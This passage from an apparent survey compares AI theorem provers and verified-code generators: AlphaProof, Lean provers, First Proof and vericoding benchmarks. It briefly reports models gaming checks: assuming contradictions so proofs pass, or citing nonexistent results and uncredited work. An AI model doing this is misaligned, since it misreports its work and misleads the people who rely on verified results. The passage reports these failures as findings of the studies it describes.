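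Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, rebuilt the engine, used a larger language model based on Google's Gemini, generated more training data, and let parallel searches share the facts they found. They also extended the geometry language to describe moving points and linear relations between quantities, as the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains. The system solved 84% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54%. That is 42 of 50 problems, according to The Decoder's *AlphaGeometry2*, which puts an average gold medalist at about 40.

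Much of that gain came from a more expressive language. AlphaGeometry could express 66% of the problems and solved 54%, or about 82% of those it could express. Its successor could express 88% and solved 84%, or about 95% of those it could express. If the language alone had improved, and the newly expressible problems had been no harder than the rest, the system would have solved 82% of 88%, or about 72%. By this rough calculation, the language accounts for 18 of the 30 percentage points gained, and the better network, search and engine together account for the other 12.

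### AlphaProof

Geometry suits a conventional engine because much of a proof follows mechanically once the right points are in place. AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, covers the rest of olympiad mathematics and works in Lean. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described the method in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in November 2025, more than a year after the system's first public success.

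AlphaProof searches for a proof one tactic at a time. Its 3-billion-parameter network takes the current goal and outputs a handful of tactics to try and an estimate of how many steps the proof still needs. The search program runs the tactics in Lean, builds a tree of the resulting goals, and mostly explores the branches that look closest to completion, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in chess and Go.

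When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the system has to prove them all. The network estimates the length of the longest proof among the parts instead of the total length, which encourages splits into parts of similar difficulty. While the search works on one part, a placeholder stands in for the others. The kernel checks the assembled proof at the end, so a mistake in tracking the parts could waste time but could not make the kernel accept a false proof.

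Hubert and colleagues first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then trained it to imitate some 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. The main stage was *reinforcement learning*, in which a system improves by trial and error toward a reward. People had written far too few formal problems for this, so the researchers used a version of Gemini to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal versions.

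Many of these translations must have been wrong, but this hardly matters for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that a network can practice on. Lean can check a proof of it, or a disproof if the mistranslation made it false, and AlphaProof spent half of its attempts trying to disprove statements. Accurate translation does matter greatly to someone who wants a particular theorem proved.

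Another program set the search budget for each problem. According to Hubert and colleagues' supplement, a problem started with 250 simulated search steps, and each failure raised the budget by 17%, up to a limit of 16,000 after 27 failures. The program rarely returned to problems that AlphaProof could prove reliably, and it dropped those that AlphaProof had disproved. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day).

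For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains after it is given the problem. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalizations. AlphaProof practices on these with the same reinforcement learning as before, and keeps trying the original. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning.

#### What the network and the search contribute

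Hubert and colleagues tested versions of the network from different stages of training to separate the effect of learning from that of search. The final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 simulated steps per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search. In geometry, by contrast, random guesses did well, probably because almost any auxiliary point is legal, whereas almost any random string of text is useless as a Lean tactic.

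The effect of more computing on the final version looks like this:

| Method and computing per problem | Past IMO problems solved (no geometry) | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Putnam is a competition for undergraduates. Going from two minutes to 12 hours of search multiplies the compute by 360 and adds about 11 points. Going from there to 500 days of training on variants multiplies the compute by another 1,000 and adds 15 to 17 points. Using that extra compute for search instead would presumably have produced part of the second gain. If each doubling of search had kept adding the same number of points, the extra search would have added 12 to 14 points. But the gains from search usually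 shrink as it continues, so training on variants probably contributed more than the difference suggests.

None of this helped much with combinatorics. According to the supplement, the solve rate in number theory rose from 38.6% at the smallest budget to 75.7% at the largest, while in combinatorics it rose only from 11.2% to 20.3%.

The conventional software inside Lean also contributes to the results. In the supplement, AlphaProof proves Problem 2 from the 2020 IMO, an inequality in four variables, in only two steps. It first cites a standard inequality between geometric and arithmetic means. It then calls `nlinarith`, a conventional procedure for proving inequalities, and gives it five facts. The network had to pick the right facts and `nlinarith` did the algebra, which is close to the division of labor in AlphaGeometry.

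### The 2024 Olympiad

In July 2024, DeepMind tested both systems on that year's IMO. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports a score of 28 out of 42, with full marks on four problems and none on the other two. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, marked the solutions. The score was at the top of the silver range. Gold started at 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

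AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4, the geometry problem, 19 seconds after it received the formal statement. It added a single point E, with angle AEB a right angle, which created the similar triangles the proof needed. AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, but neither combinatorics problem. One of the three it solved was Problem 6, the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved.

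Experts translated all six problems into Lean by hand. Four of them asked contestants to find an answer before proving it, such as all functions with some property, and a Lean theorem has to state the answer. Hubert and colleagues therefore had Gemini 1.5 Pro produce hundreds of candidate answers with the help of Python. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones and then attempted full proofs of the rest. The candidates included the correct answer for all four problems, even Problem 5, which AlphaProof never proved. A system that only had to state an answer might have looked successful on that problem.

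Each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each. DeepMind's score is therefore good evidence that a network and a checker could find proofs at this level, but not that they could do so under contest conditions.

### Whole proofs and repeated training

AlphaProof calls Lean after every tactic. Many open-source provers instead write the whole proof in one go, then submit it to Lean. At test time, Lean only filters a batch of finished attempts. Hubert and colleagues credit Baldur with pioneering this design, and note that the DeepSeek-Prover and Kimina-Prover models mix explanations in ordinary language with the formal proof.

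These systems generally improve through *expert iteration*. The model attempts a large set of problems, Lean rejects the failed proofs, and the developers train the model on the accepted ones. The improved model then attempts the problems again. Goedel-Prover-V2 is a Lean specialist trained this way from Qwen3, a general-purpose open model.

Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, used Lean first to filter training problems and then to reward proofs. They translated problems into Lean, had Goedel-Prover-V2 attempt each one twice, and kept a problem if Lean accepted at least one proof. They trained their model on the resulting set of about 800,000 examples, from easy to hard. They then added reinforcement learning, in which a proof earned a reward only if Lean accepted it and it proved the right statement. For this stage they used only problems that the model had solved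 between one and five times in eight attempts, because a problem it always or never solves gives it no mix of successes and failures to compare.

The reward added only a modest gain to what the filter had achieved. Leang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of their filtered data, from which the model had already learned most of what it could. That seems plausible, although longer or better-tuned reinforcement learning might also have gained more.

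For the last stage of training, they didn't check much of the data with Lean. They generated variants of the existing statements, had the model write one proof for each, and checked only that the proof referred to the intended statement. When they later ran a sample of 2,000 of these proofs through Lean, 87.8% passed. Evidently a generator can learn from data that includes some bad proofs, and the final check still catches any bad proofs it writes.

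The finished version with 4 billion parameters solved 86.1% of miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, within 32 attempts, compared with 82.4% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which has 671 billion parameters.

Specialized training clearly makes a large difference. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (Nabi, Vogl and Nabi, 2026) isolated its effect by comparing two sizes of Qwen3 with the Goedel-Prover-V2 models made from them, giving each model the same prompt and 32 attempts per problem. At 8 billion parameters, the general model solved 6.8% of miniF2F and the specialized model solved 42.0%. At 32 billion, they solved 12.7% and 48.6%. Supplying relevant theorems with the problem, either from Mathlib or from a map of related results, never raised the solve rate by more than three points and sometimes lowered it.

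These specialists scored much lower than Lean provers usually do on miniF2F. The identical prompt makes the comparison fair, but it probably suits the specialists less well than the one they trained on, so the experiment may understate the value of specialized training. The experiment also attributes the 35-point advantage to the network, although some of it is due to Lean, because Goedel-Prover-V2 learned from proofs that Lean had accepted.

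### Lemmas and error messages

One wrong step makes a whole proof invalid. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the generator gets each one right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Each attempt at the full proof then succeeds with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the generator needs about eight attempts on average and writes about 165 steps. If it can check each step separately and redo only the failures, it writes about 22 steps on average.

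Splitting a theorem into lemmas lets a generator work on them one by one. In Lean, the generator can state each lemma with `sorry` in place of its proof, and Lean checks whether the theorem would follow. If it would not, the generator can drop the plan before spending effort on the lemmas. Lean thus checks the plan as well as the finished proof. Draft, Sketch, and Prove (2022) took its plans from informal proofs, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was later trained with reinforcement learning to break theorems into subgoals. The method helps only if the generator can find lemmas that are true, useful, and easier to prove than the theorem itself.

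A generator can also use the checker's error messages to repair a failed proof. Goedel-Prover-V2's training included this self-correction, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover can run many such repairs in parallel.

Nabi and colleagues used repair in all of their tests, so their experiment cannot show how much the messages contributed. They ran each model under four conditions, which differed in the extra material supplied with the problem. The smaller Goedel-Prover-V2 model solved 27 more problems when its 32 attempts were split evenly among the four conditions than when all 32 used the plain condition. The other models gained between 5 and 22 problems. The cost formula assumes independent attempts, but these results suggest that attempts from the same prompt are far from independent. A model that has misunderstood a problem tends to misunderstand it again, and changing the prompt can help even when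 the added material is of little use on average.

### General models with Lean as a tool

One practical drawback of specialized provers is that Mathlib changes constantly, so a model trained on one version learns names that later versions drop. In *Ax-Prover*, Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2025) observed DeepSeek-Prover-V2 using a lemma that Mathlib's maintainers had deprecated almost two months before the model's release. Their system, Ax-Prover, gives a general-purpose model (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in most of the tests) access to Lean and to search engines for Mathlib, without any further training.

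The model writes an outline in ordinary language, turns each step into a Lean claim ending in `sorry`, and fills the gaps in order. At any time, it can inspect the current goal, look up theorems, and check for Lean errors. On a set of difficult problems, it made about 100 tool calls per problem, including 37 edits to the proof and 31 requests for Lean's diagnostics. A separate agent then compiles the file and looks for errors and leftover uses of `sorry`. Breen and colleagues found this check necessary because the model sometimes stopped while errors remained.

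Ax-Prover solved 51% of 300 competition problems, while Claude Sonnet 4 without tools solved 5%. On abstract algebra exercises, they solved 64% and 8% respectively, and on quantum mechanics theorems, 96% and 40%. Ax-Prover also did better than the specialist provers. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, for example, solved 24% of the algebra exercises and 61% of the quantum theorems, many of which use definitions missing from Mathlib.

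The difference between 5% and 51% can't all be credited to the tools, because the bare model had to write the complete proof in a single attempt, whereas Ax-Prover could call the model up to 200 times. Separating the effect of the tools from that of the extra calls would require giving the bare model 200 attempts without feedback.

An indirect comparison suggests that more independent attempts would not close the gap. On PutnamBench, a collection of formal problems from the Putnam competition, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 47 problems with 1,024 independent attempts at each. Ax-Prover, this time with Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 92 in a single run of at most 400 calls. The underlying models differ, so this is not an ablation either, but it fits the evidence that repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way. Seed-Prover solved 329 of the same problems with much more computing, and Hilbert, which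 combines a general model with a specialized prover, solved 462.

The costs support the same conclusion. Breen and colleagues paid about $4,000 to run Ax-Prover on 1,000 problems. One attempt per problem with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 cost $300, but 1,024 attempts per problem would have cost about $307,000. General models have also improved since then. In Nabi and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 74.8% of miniF2F with only error messages to help it, far more than either Goedel-Prover-V2 model under the same conditions. They also report that Leanstral 1.5, a general coding agent released in 2026, solves nearly all of that benchmark.

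## Contest and benchmark comparisons of formal and informal mathematical reasoning

After finding a proof, a generator that writes Lean must also express it in a formal language that allows no gaps, a step that a generator writing prose can skip. Checked mathematics can keep up with unchecked mathematics only if this extra step doesn't make the generator fail on too many problems or take too many resources.

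### The 2025 Olympiad

At the IMO in July 2025, developers tried both formal and informal approaches on the same six problems. OpenAI scored 35 of 42 points, just enough for gold, with a general-purpose reasoning model that wrote ordinary prose. Google DeepMind, whose 2024 entry had relied on Lean, switched to prose with a version of Gemini called Deep Think and got the same score. Both models read the problems in English and worked within the contestants' nine-hour limit. IMO coordinators marked DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI recruited three former medalists to mark its own.

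ByteDance entered Seed-Prover, which works in Lean. In three days it solved four problems and part of a fifth, earning 30 points and a silver medal. It completed the fifth after the deadline. The start-up Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had produced formally verified solutions to five problems. Lean systems still need someone to write, or at least check, a formal version of each problem.

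All four systems eventually solved Problems 1 to 5, and none solved Problem 6. The systems that wrote in Lean therefore solved every problem that the prose systems did, although Seed-Prover took much longer. Elapsed time is a poor measure of the computation used, since a large cluster can do more in nine hours than a small one in three days. The contest also has only six problems, so a single proof is worth a sixth of the marks.

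### The same models with and without Lean

A better test gives one model the same problems in both forms. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang et al., 2026) did this with 200 theorems in mathematical analysis, half at undergraduate level and half from PhD qualifying exams. For each theorem, three open models each wrote one prose proof, which GPT-5.5 graded, and 32 Lean proofs. A theorem counted as formally proved if Lean accepted any of the 32.

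| Model | Undergraduate, prose (of 100) | Undergraduate, Lean (of 100) | PhD level, prose (of 100) | PhD level, Lean (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85 | 7 | 66 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 66 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 may have accepted some incorrect proofs, but grading errors can't explain a gap this large. It accepted 165 of GLM-5.1's prose proofs, while GLM-5.1 proved only one theorem in Lean, so nearly all of the 165 would have to be wrong. The models may have recalled some of the prose proofs, since solutions to textbook exercises and old exams are easy to find online. But if a model has memorized a proof and still can't write it in Lean, the difficulty lies in using Lean rather than in the mathematics.

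Pu and colleagues do not compare costs, but the success rates they report allow a rough estimate. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking succeeded in 85% of its prose attempts at the undergraduate theorems and in 2.09% of its individual Lean attempts. If both kinds of attempt cost the same, an accepted Lean proof costs about 41 times as much as an accepted prose proof. At PhD level, where the rates were 66% and 0.66%, it costs 100 times as much. These figures leave out the cost of grading the prose proofs, which is the main expense that Lean avoids.

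The models in this experiment had to write Lean without error messages or a way to look things up in Mathlib. Experienced Lean users would probably struggle under those conditions too. In Breen and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 improved greatly with tools and extra calls, which suggests that the gap between prose and Lean is much narrower for a well-equipped system. The gap might also be smaller for the strongest models, but Pu and colleagues give no prose score for GPT-5.5, which had the best Lean results, with 16 undergraduate theorems and 5 at PhD level in eight attempts each.

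### Why the Lean versions fail

One of the undergraduate theorems is that if a function is integrable, its integral over a sufficiently small set is as small as we like. The size of a set can be infinite, so Mathlib measures it in the extended nonnegative real numbers, but the integral is an ordinary real number. A textbook proof can ignore the difference, but Lean rejects a proof that confuses the two number systems. This confusion was the most common type error in the failures that Pu and colleagues examined. Even more attempts failed because they cited Mathlib theorems under invented names or left gaps.

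*MathAdv* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which many failed proofs start from a reasonable idea but then miss a step, use an unsuitable tactic or cite a nonexistent lemma. Formal definitions occasionally help, because some problems that look hard in ordinary language need only a suitable example and a few checks once the model unfolds the definitions.

Formal proofs are also harder to write when the library lacks a standard result, because a Lean author has to prove it, whereas a prose author can just cite it. *TheoremBench* (Pham, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) tested four small provers on classical theorems that people had already formalized. Given only the final statement, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 5.3% of the theorems within 64 attempts. It proved 26.3% when it was also given the earlier results that the human proof had used. Goedel-Prover-V2 rose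 from 5.3% to 12.3%, and an older Goedel model did not improve at all. Across the solved tasks, DeepSeek's proofs typically had about 8 times as many tokens as the human versions, and Goedel-Prover-V2's had about 16 times as many.

In *Live Lean Triathlon*, Cao, Qiu and colleagues ran into the same obstacle when they built a benchmark of 110 theorem statements. They wrote out informal proofs in careful steps and had an AI agent translate them into Lean, revising the text whenever the agent got stuck. They have complete Lean proofs for 41 theorems. The other 69 still contain `sorry` because finishing them would have taken too much work. One mode of the benchmark gives a model the formal statement and an informal proof that an expert has verified. Scores in that mode should measure almost only the difficulty of translation, since the model does not have to discover a proof.

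### Sampling budgets on miniF2F

On competition problems, Lean systems went from good to nearly perfect in four months. Jiang and colleagues collected the scores that developers reported on the 244 test problems of miniF2F, along with the number of attempts behind each score:

| System | Date (2025) | Solved | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April | 88.9% | 8,192 attempts |
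| Kimina-Prover, with training at test time | July | 92.2% | at most about 42,000 attempts (estimate) |
| Delta-Prover | July | 95.9% | 16,384 attempts |
| Seed-Prover | July | 99.6% | nested rounds of refinement, no total disclosed |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | August | 92.6% | 1,024 attempts |
| Hilbert | September | 99.2% | up to 11,300 model calls |

The table is not a ranking because the budgets differ too much. Goedel-Prover-V2 scored lower than Delta-Prover but used a sixteenth of the attempts, and Seed-Prover's rounds of refinement can't be converted into a number of independent attempts. For a single model, however, a much larger budget brings only a modest gain. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 82.4% of the problems with 32 attempts, and using 256 times as many added 6.5 percentage points, or about 16 problems.

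Comparing a Lean system's best of 8,192 attempts with a single prose answer is less unfair than it may seem, because a prose system that wrote 8,192 proofs would have no checker to pick out the right one. For some of its answers to a set of research problems in February 2026, OpenAI presented the best of a few attempts, as chosen by people, but people could hardly do this for thousands. A fair comparison would therefore give both systems the same total resources, including those used to select an answer, rather than limit both to one attempt.

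### PutnamBench and the 2025 Putnam exam

With miniF2F nearly solved, developers moved to PutnamBench, where the best score also rose quickly. Hilbert held the record at roughly 70% of the problems until Aleph Prover overtook it. Logical Intelligence, which makes Aleph Prover, reports that the prover solved 94.8% in Lean and that a further run, still in progress, had reached 97%. The company says this essentially settles the question of whether results in prose and Lean differ on this benchmark. A score that high leaves little room for prose to do better, but the company is reporting on its own product, and the benchmark covers only undergraduate competition problems.

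The last few problems were expensive. According to Logical Intelligence, unsolved problems that went into a later run had typically already cost $100 in the first run and $300 in the second. People had corrected the formal statements of a further 12 problems.

Faulty statements can distort a formal score in either direction. If a mistranslation makes a theorem false, no system can legitimately prove it, and if it makes the theorem trivial, every system can prove it easily. People reading informal proofs correct small slips without noticing. One of the exam questions in *MA-ProofBench* asks for a proof that a closed convex set in a certain kind of space always contains a point nearest to any given point. This fails for the empty set, but no examiner would deduct marks for ignoring that case. Pu and colleagues had to add the assumption that the set is nonempty to the formal version, because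 otherwise even a model that could give the standard proof would have scored zero on the question.

*MerLean-Prover* (2026) reports Lean proofs of all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam exam. The system organizes general models into agents that plan, check and write Lean, without special training. It proved 10 of 23 theorems from PhD qualifying exams, while the best open-source competitor proved 8. Lean no longer seems to be much of an obstacle on contest problems, at least for systems that can make many attempts, but it still is one in graduate mathematics, where proofs depend on more theory.

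### Research problems in prose

First Proof tests informal mathematical reasoning on research problems rather than exam problems. Its organizers give AI systems problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. The first batch, in February 2026, was open to anyone for a week. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems, and that some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

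For the second batch, the organizers ran the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that four systems had 24 hours to write ten solutions of at most 12 pages each, with no human help. Two or three expert referees judged each solution without knowing which system had produced it. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution needed at most minor revisions. The best single system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. One solution, in the theory of random differential equations, took a new approach that impressed the referees.

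Abouzaid and colleagues' account of the failures is the best argument for formal proof in any of these comparisons. The systems often worked out the routine parts in great detail but glossed over the hardest step, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the result. Lean would have rejected every one of these proofs, as well as one system's proof that the answer to a problem was no when it was yes.

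The referees also caught faults that Lean would miss. Several solutions to a discrete geometry problem followed a recent paper by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, without crediting him. In places they followed it line by line and used the same labels.

Prose proofs have improved since then. Jiang and colleagues report that in the third batch, whose results appeared in October 2026, ProofCouncil passed nine of ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed seven. ProofCouncil is a *harness*, a program that coordinates many calls to existing models. Of the other three systems, MerLean passed four, Siege three and Humanize none. A solution could pass with minor errors that were easy to correct. Jiang and colleagues warn against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

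Under the new scoring, an incorrect solution could lose points, while a blank one scored zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which reuses the ten problems, notes that Siege left five of them blank. Three of its five submitted solutions passed, so its own checks had failed to screen out the other two. A Lean system would submit only the answers that the kernel accepted.

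Prose proofs can be cheap to generate. In the second batch, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attempted all ten problems for $117, or about $12 each, while the most expensive harness cost $4,799. In the third batch, Astra's run cost $36. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, about 52 times as much, and passed two more problems, although the two systems also used different models and tools.

Refereeing costs far more than generating the cheapest of these proofs. For the second batch, 30 experts met for two days to judge 39 solutions, or up to a day and a half of expert time per solution. At $800 a day, that time would cost about $1,200 for an answer that ChatGPT wrote for $12. A formal proof could save most of this money, but somebody would still have to review the formal statement. For *MA-ProofBench*, three experts independently reviewed each statement after others had written it. Checking a statement of a few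 lines still takes much less work than refereeing a 12-page argument, particularly one whose weakest step is hard to spot.

First Proof does not show how many of these problems the same systems could have solved in Lean. Finding out would require a second run in which each system had the same budget but had to submit formal proofs of Lean statements that the problems' authors had approved.

### The choice of problems

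Contest problems have short solutions by design, since contestants have to find and write them in a few hours. First Proof also limits length, requiring the known human solutions to fit on 8 pages in the second batch and 12 in the third. Success on such problems is weak evidence that a system can write a correct 100-page proof, in prose or in Lean. Length could affect the two differently, because a referee may lose track of a long argument, while Lean's kernel checks every step by the same rules. However, the Lean author has to supply all the intermediate steps.

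Formal benchmarks also tend to contain problems that are easy to state in Lean. Lean's own benchmark, lean-eval, accepts hard problems that can be stated mostly with existing Mathlib definitions, plus perhaps a page of setup. It gives preference to problems with a published informal solution, so it tests formalization more than discovery. Cao and colleagues left out theorems that would have required rewriting core parts of Mathlib, and they avoided much of physics because the basic concepts were not available. These rules are sensible for a benchmark, but they exclude the tasks for which formal proof takes the most work.

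First Proof had no such restriction. One of its second-batch problems concerns "properly proximal" von Neumann algebras, a notion from recent research that somebody would very likely have to define in Lean before a prover could start. Another is to find a combinatorial interpretation of certain coefficients. Lean can check a proof that a proposed interpretation gives the right numbers, but whether it counts as an interpretation or merely restates the definition is a matter of mathematical taste that no formal specification of the problem could settle.

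Organizers also select problems according to what current models can do. Before the second batch of First Proof, several models had 30 minutes to try each candidate problem, and none solved any of the ten that the organizers kept. lean-eval usually excludes problems that a single query to Aristotle solves, which its author acknowledges puts Aristotle at a disadvantage on the leaderboard. A low score on such a set does not mean that a system would fail on a typical problem of the same kind.

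Models may have seen older problems in training, which probably helps them write prose proofs more than Lean proofs, because books and websites contain far more olympiad solutions in prose than in Lean. A comparison on old problems could therefore exaggerate how much harder it is for models to write formal proofs. First Proof avoids this by using problems with unpublished solutions, and Cao and colleagues plan to add 20 new statements to their benchmark every six months. Cao and colleagues also look for theorems with no formal proof online, so that a model can't copy Lean code, though it may still have read the proof in a textbook.

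## Benchmark experiments on generating verified programs

Writing a verified program gives a generator more freedom than proving a given theorem, because it can often change the program if the proof becomes too hard. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this task *vericoding*, in which a language model receives a formal specification and writes code with a proof that the code meets it. In "vibe coding", a model writes code from a request in ordinary language, without a proof that the code is correct.

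### How a generator repairs a failed attempt

Most of these experiments let the model try again after the verifier rejects its program. Bursuc and colleagues use the following loop:

1. The model receives a file containing the specification, with gaps where the code and the proof belong.
2. The model fills the gaps.
3. A script searches the new text for tricks, such as an instruction to assume something false, from which anything follows. It then puts the text into the original file, so the model cannot alter the specification.
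4. The verifier checks the file.
5. If the file passes, the task is solved. Otherwise the model gets its last attempt back with the error messages and tries again, up to five times on most tasks.

Suppose the task is to divide a by b using only addition and subtraction, and to return the quotient q and the remainder r. The `requires` and `ensures` lines are given, and the model writes the rest:

```dafny
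method Divide(a: nat, b: nat) returns (q: nat, r: nat)
  requires b > 0
  ensures a == q * b + r
  ensures r < b
{
  q, r := 0, a;
  while r >= b
  {
    q, r := q + 1, r - b;
  }
}
```

This code is correct. To divide 17 by 5, it starts with q = 0 and r = 17, then reaches 1 and 12, 2 and 7, and finally 3 and 2. But Dafny rejects it, reporting that it could not prove the postcondition `a == q * b + r`. Dafny does not run the loop, because there are infinitely many values of a and b to try. After the loop, it assumes only that the loop condition is false and that any *loop invariant* holds. A loop invariant is a condition, stated by the programmer, that holds at every pass. Dafny can prove `r < b`, because otherwise the loop would have continued, but it cannot prove the other postcondition without an invariant.

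In the second round, the model adds one line:

```dafny
  while r >= b
    invariant a == q * b + r
  {
    q, r := q + 1, r - b;
  }
```

In the example, 5q + r is 17 at every pass. In general, the invariant holds at the start because 0 × b + a = a, and each pass preserves it because (q + 1)b + (r − b) = qb + r. When the loop ends, the invariant is the missing postcondition. Because r falls by b on each pass, Dafny also confirms that the loop ends, and it accepts the program.

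The first error message didn't show whether the code or the proof was at fault. If the model had written `while r > b`, the program would still divide 17 by 5 correctly, but for 10 divided by 5 it would return a quotient of 1 and a remainder of 5. Dafny would again report an unproved postcondition, this time `r < b`, and the code would need to change. People also leave out invariants. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) prints an example program that counts certain numbers in a loop. Its only invariant bounds the loop counter and does not include the count, so Dafny could not derive the postcondition from it.

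### Three tasks with different success rates

Success rates vary greatly with what the model receives and what it has to write:

| Task | The model receives | The model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof only | Specification and code | Invariants, lemmas and other proof material |
| Code and proof | Specification | Code and proof |
| Full task | Description in ordinary language | Specification, code and proof |

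The division example is a code-and-proof task. In a proof-only task, the model cannot substitute simpler code when the given code is awkward to verify. In the full task, it could write a specification so weak that almost any program would meet it, so researchers also have to judge the specification.

### The vericoding benchmark

The benchmark that Bursuc and colleagues released in September 2025 has 12,504 specifications: 3,029 for Dafny, 2,334 for Verus and 7,141 for Lean. Verus is an automated verifier for programs written in Rust. The tasks come from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of numerical libraries, and language models translated many of them from one tool's language to another's. After removing faulty tasks and setting aside 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications, the researchers scored between 2,100 and 2,400 tasks per tool.

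| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Solved by the best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The well-known figures of 82%, 44% and 27% are in the first row. There, a task counts as solved if any of nine models solved it, so each task got up to 45 attempts instead of five. This is legitimate because the checker verifies the solutions, but the second row is more relevant to someone buying a single model.

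The same caution applies to proof-only tasks in Dafny. On an older set of 782 programs, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 96% about a year later, but the first score is for one model, Claude 3 Opus, and the second is for several models combined. The best single model in the later results, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%, so the single-model gain is 21 percentage points rather than 28.

The models wrote plausible code easily and had more trouble with the proofs. Longer solutions were more often wrong, but the length of the specification was a poor predictor of correctness. In a separate test on 157 tasks, adding a description in ordinary language did not significantly improve the results.

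The tasks also differ between tools, which distorts the comparison. About a quarter of the scored Lean tasks use a new Lean feature for reasoning about programs, and the models together solved 7.6% of them. Without those tasks, the Lean rate would be about 33%. Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a sample of accepted solutions and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak.

### The same algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean

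Zhao and colleagues built AlgoVeri to remove this distortion. Experts wrote equivalent specifications in all three tools for 77 textbook algorithms, including balanced search trees, shortest paths and maximum flow. These are hard to verify because a proof has to cover a whole data structure at once. For example, it is fairly easy to prove that one rotation in a red-black tree keeps the elements in order, but harder to prove that an insertion keeps the whole tree balanced.

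In each cell below, the first number is the share of programs that the verifier accepted. The second is the share that a language model also judged to implement the requested algorithm.

| Model | Repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 | 49% / 43% | 14% / 12% | 23% / 12% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 15 | 56% / 40% | 26% / 25% | 9% / 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 | 21% / 14% | 8% / 7% | 13% / 7% |

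Dafny comes first in every row, but the order of Verus and Lean depends on the model. GPT-5.3 Codex got 18 accepted programs in Lean and 11 in Verus, and nine in each remained after the second judgment. With only 77 problems, each success adds 1.3 percentage points.

The division program helps explain the differences. In Dafny, q is a whole number with no upper limit, but in a normal Verus program it is a machine integer, so the proof must also show that q + 1 never exceeds the largest number that fits. That follows from q being at most a, but the model may have to state this explicitly. Verus also separates the mathematical numbers used in specifications from the machine numbers that a program computes with, and models confuse the two. In Lean, the model has to supply many proof steps that Dafny's solver finds by itself.

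Training and test conditions also matter. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models have learned Lean mostly from mathematics, and that Verus is at a disadvantage because it is newer and has fewer published programs than Dafny. They also note that a person writing Lean constantly sees the state of the proof, whereas their models saw it only five times per task. AlgoVeri's identical specifications further handicap Lean, because experts would not normally write them that way in Lean.

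Many of the programs that failed the second judgment were correct but simpler than requested, such as a structure for tracking connected groups without the shortcut that makes it fast. Others relied on tricks like assuming a contradiction. A specification that covers only the result permits a slow algorithm, so a user who needs a fast one has to specify speed or test for it separately.

Repeated repair helped the stronger models most. Over 15 rounds, Gemini-3 Flash nearly tripled its success rate in Dafny, while the open models soon stopped improving. Using ten separate runs instead of one raised GPT-OSS-120B's share of accepted Dafny programs from 21% to 44%.

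By October 2026, the Lean scores were out of date. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system, EasyProver, resolved all 77 AlgoVeri tasks in Lean. A task counts as resolved if the system proves or disproves the theorem, so this is not the same as writing 77 verified programs.

### From a description to a verified program

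In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) measured each step separately. Their benchmark has 1,006 programming-contest problems from LeetCode and Codeforces, to be solved in Rust and verified with Verus. They graded code by running tests. For specifications, they checked whether the preconditions matched an expert's version and whether the postconditions accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no error messages.

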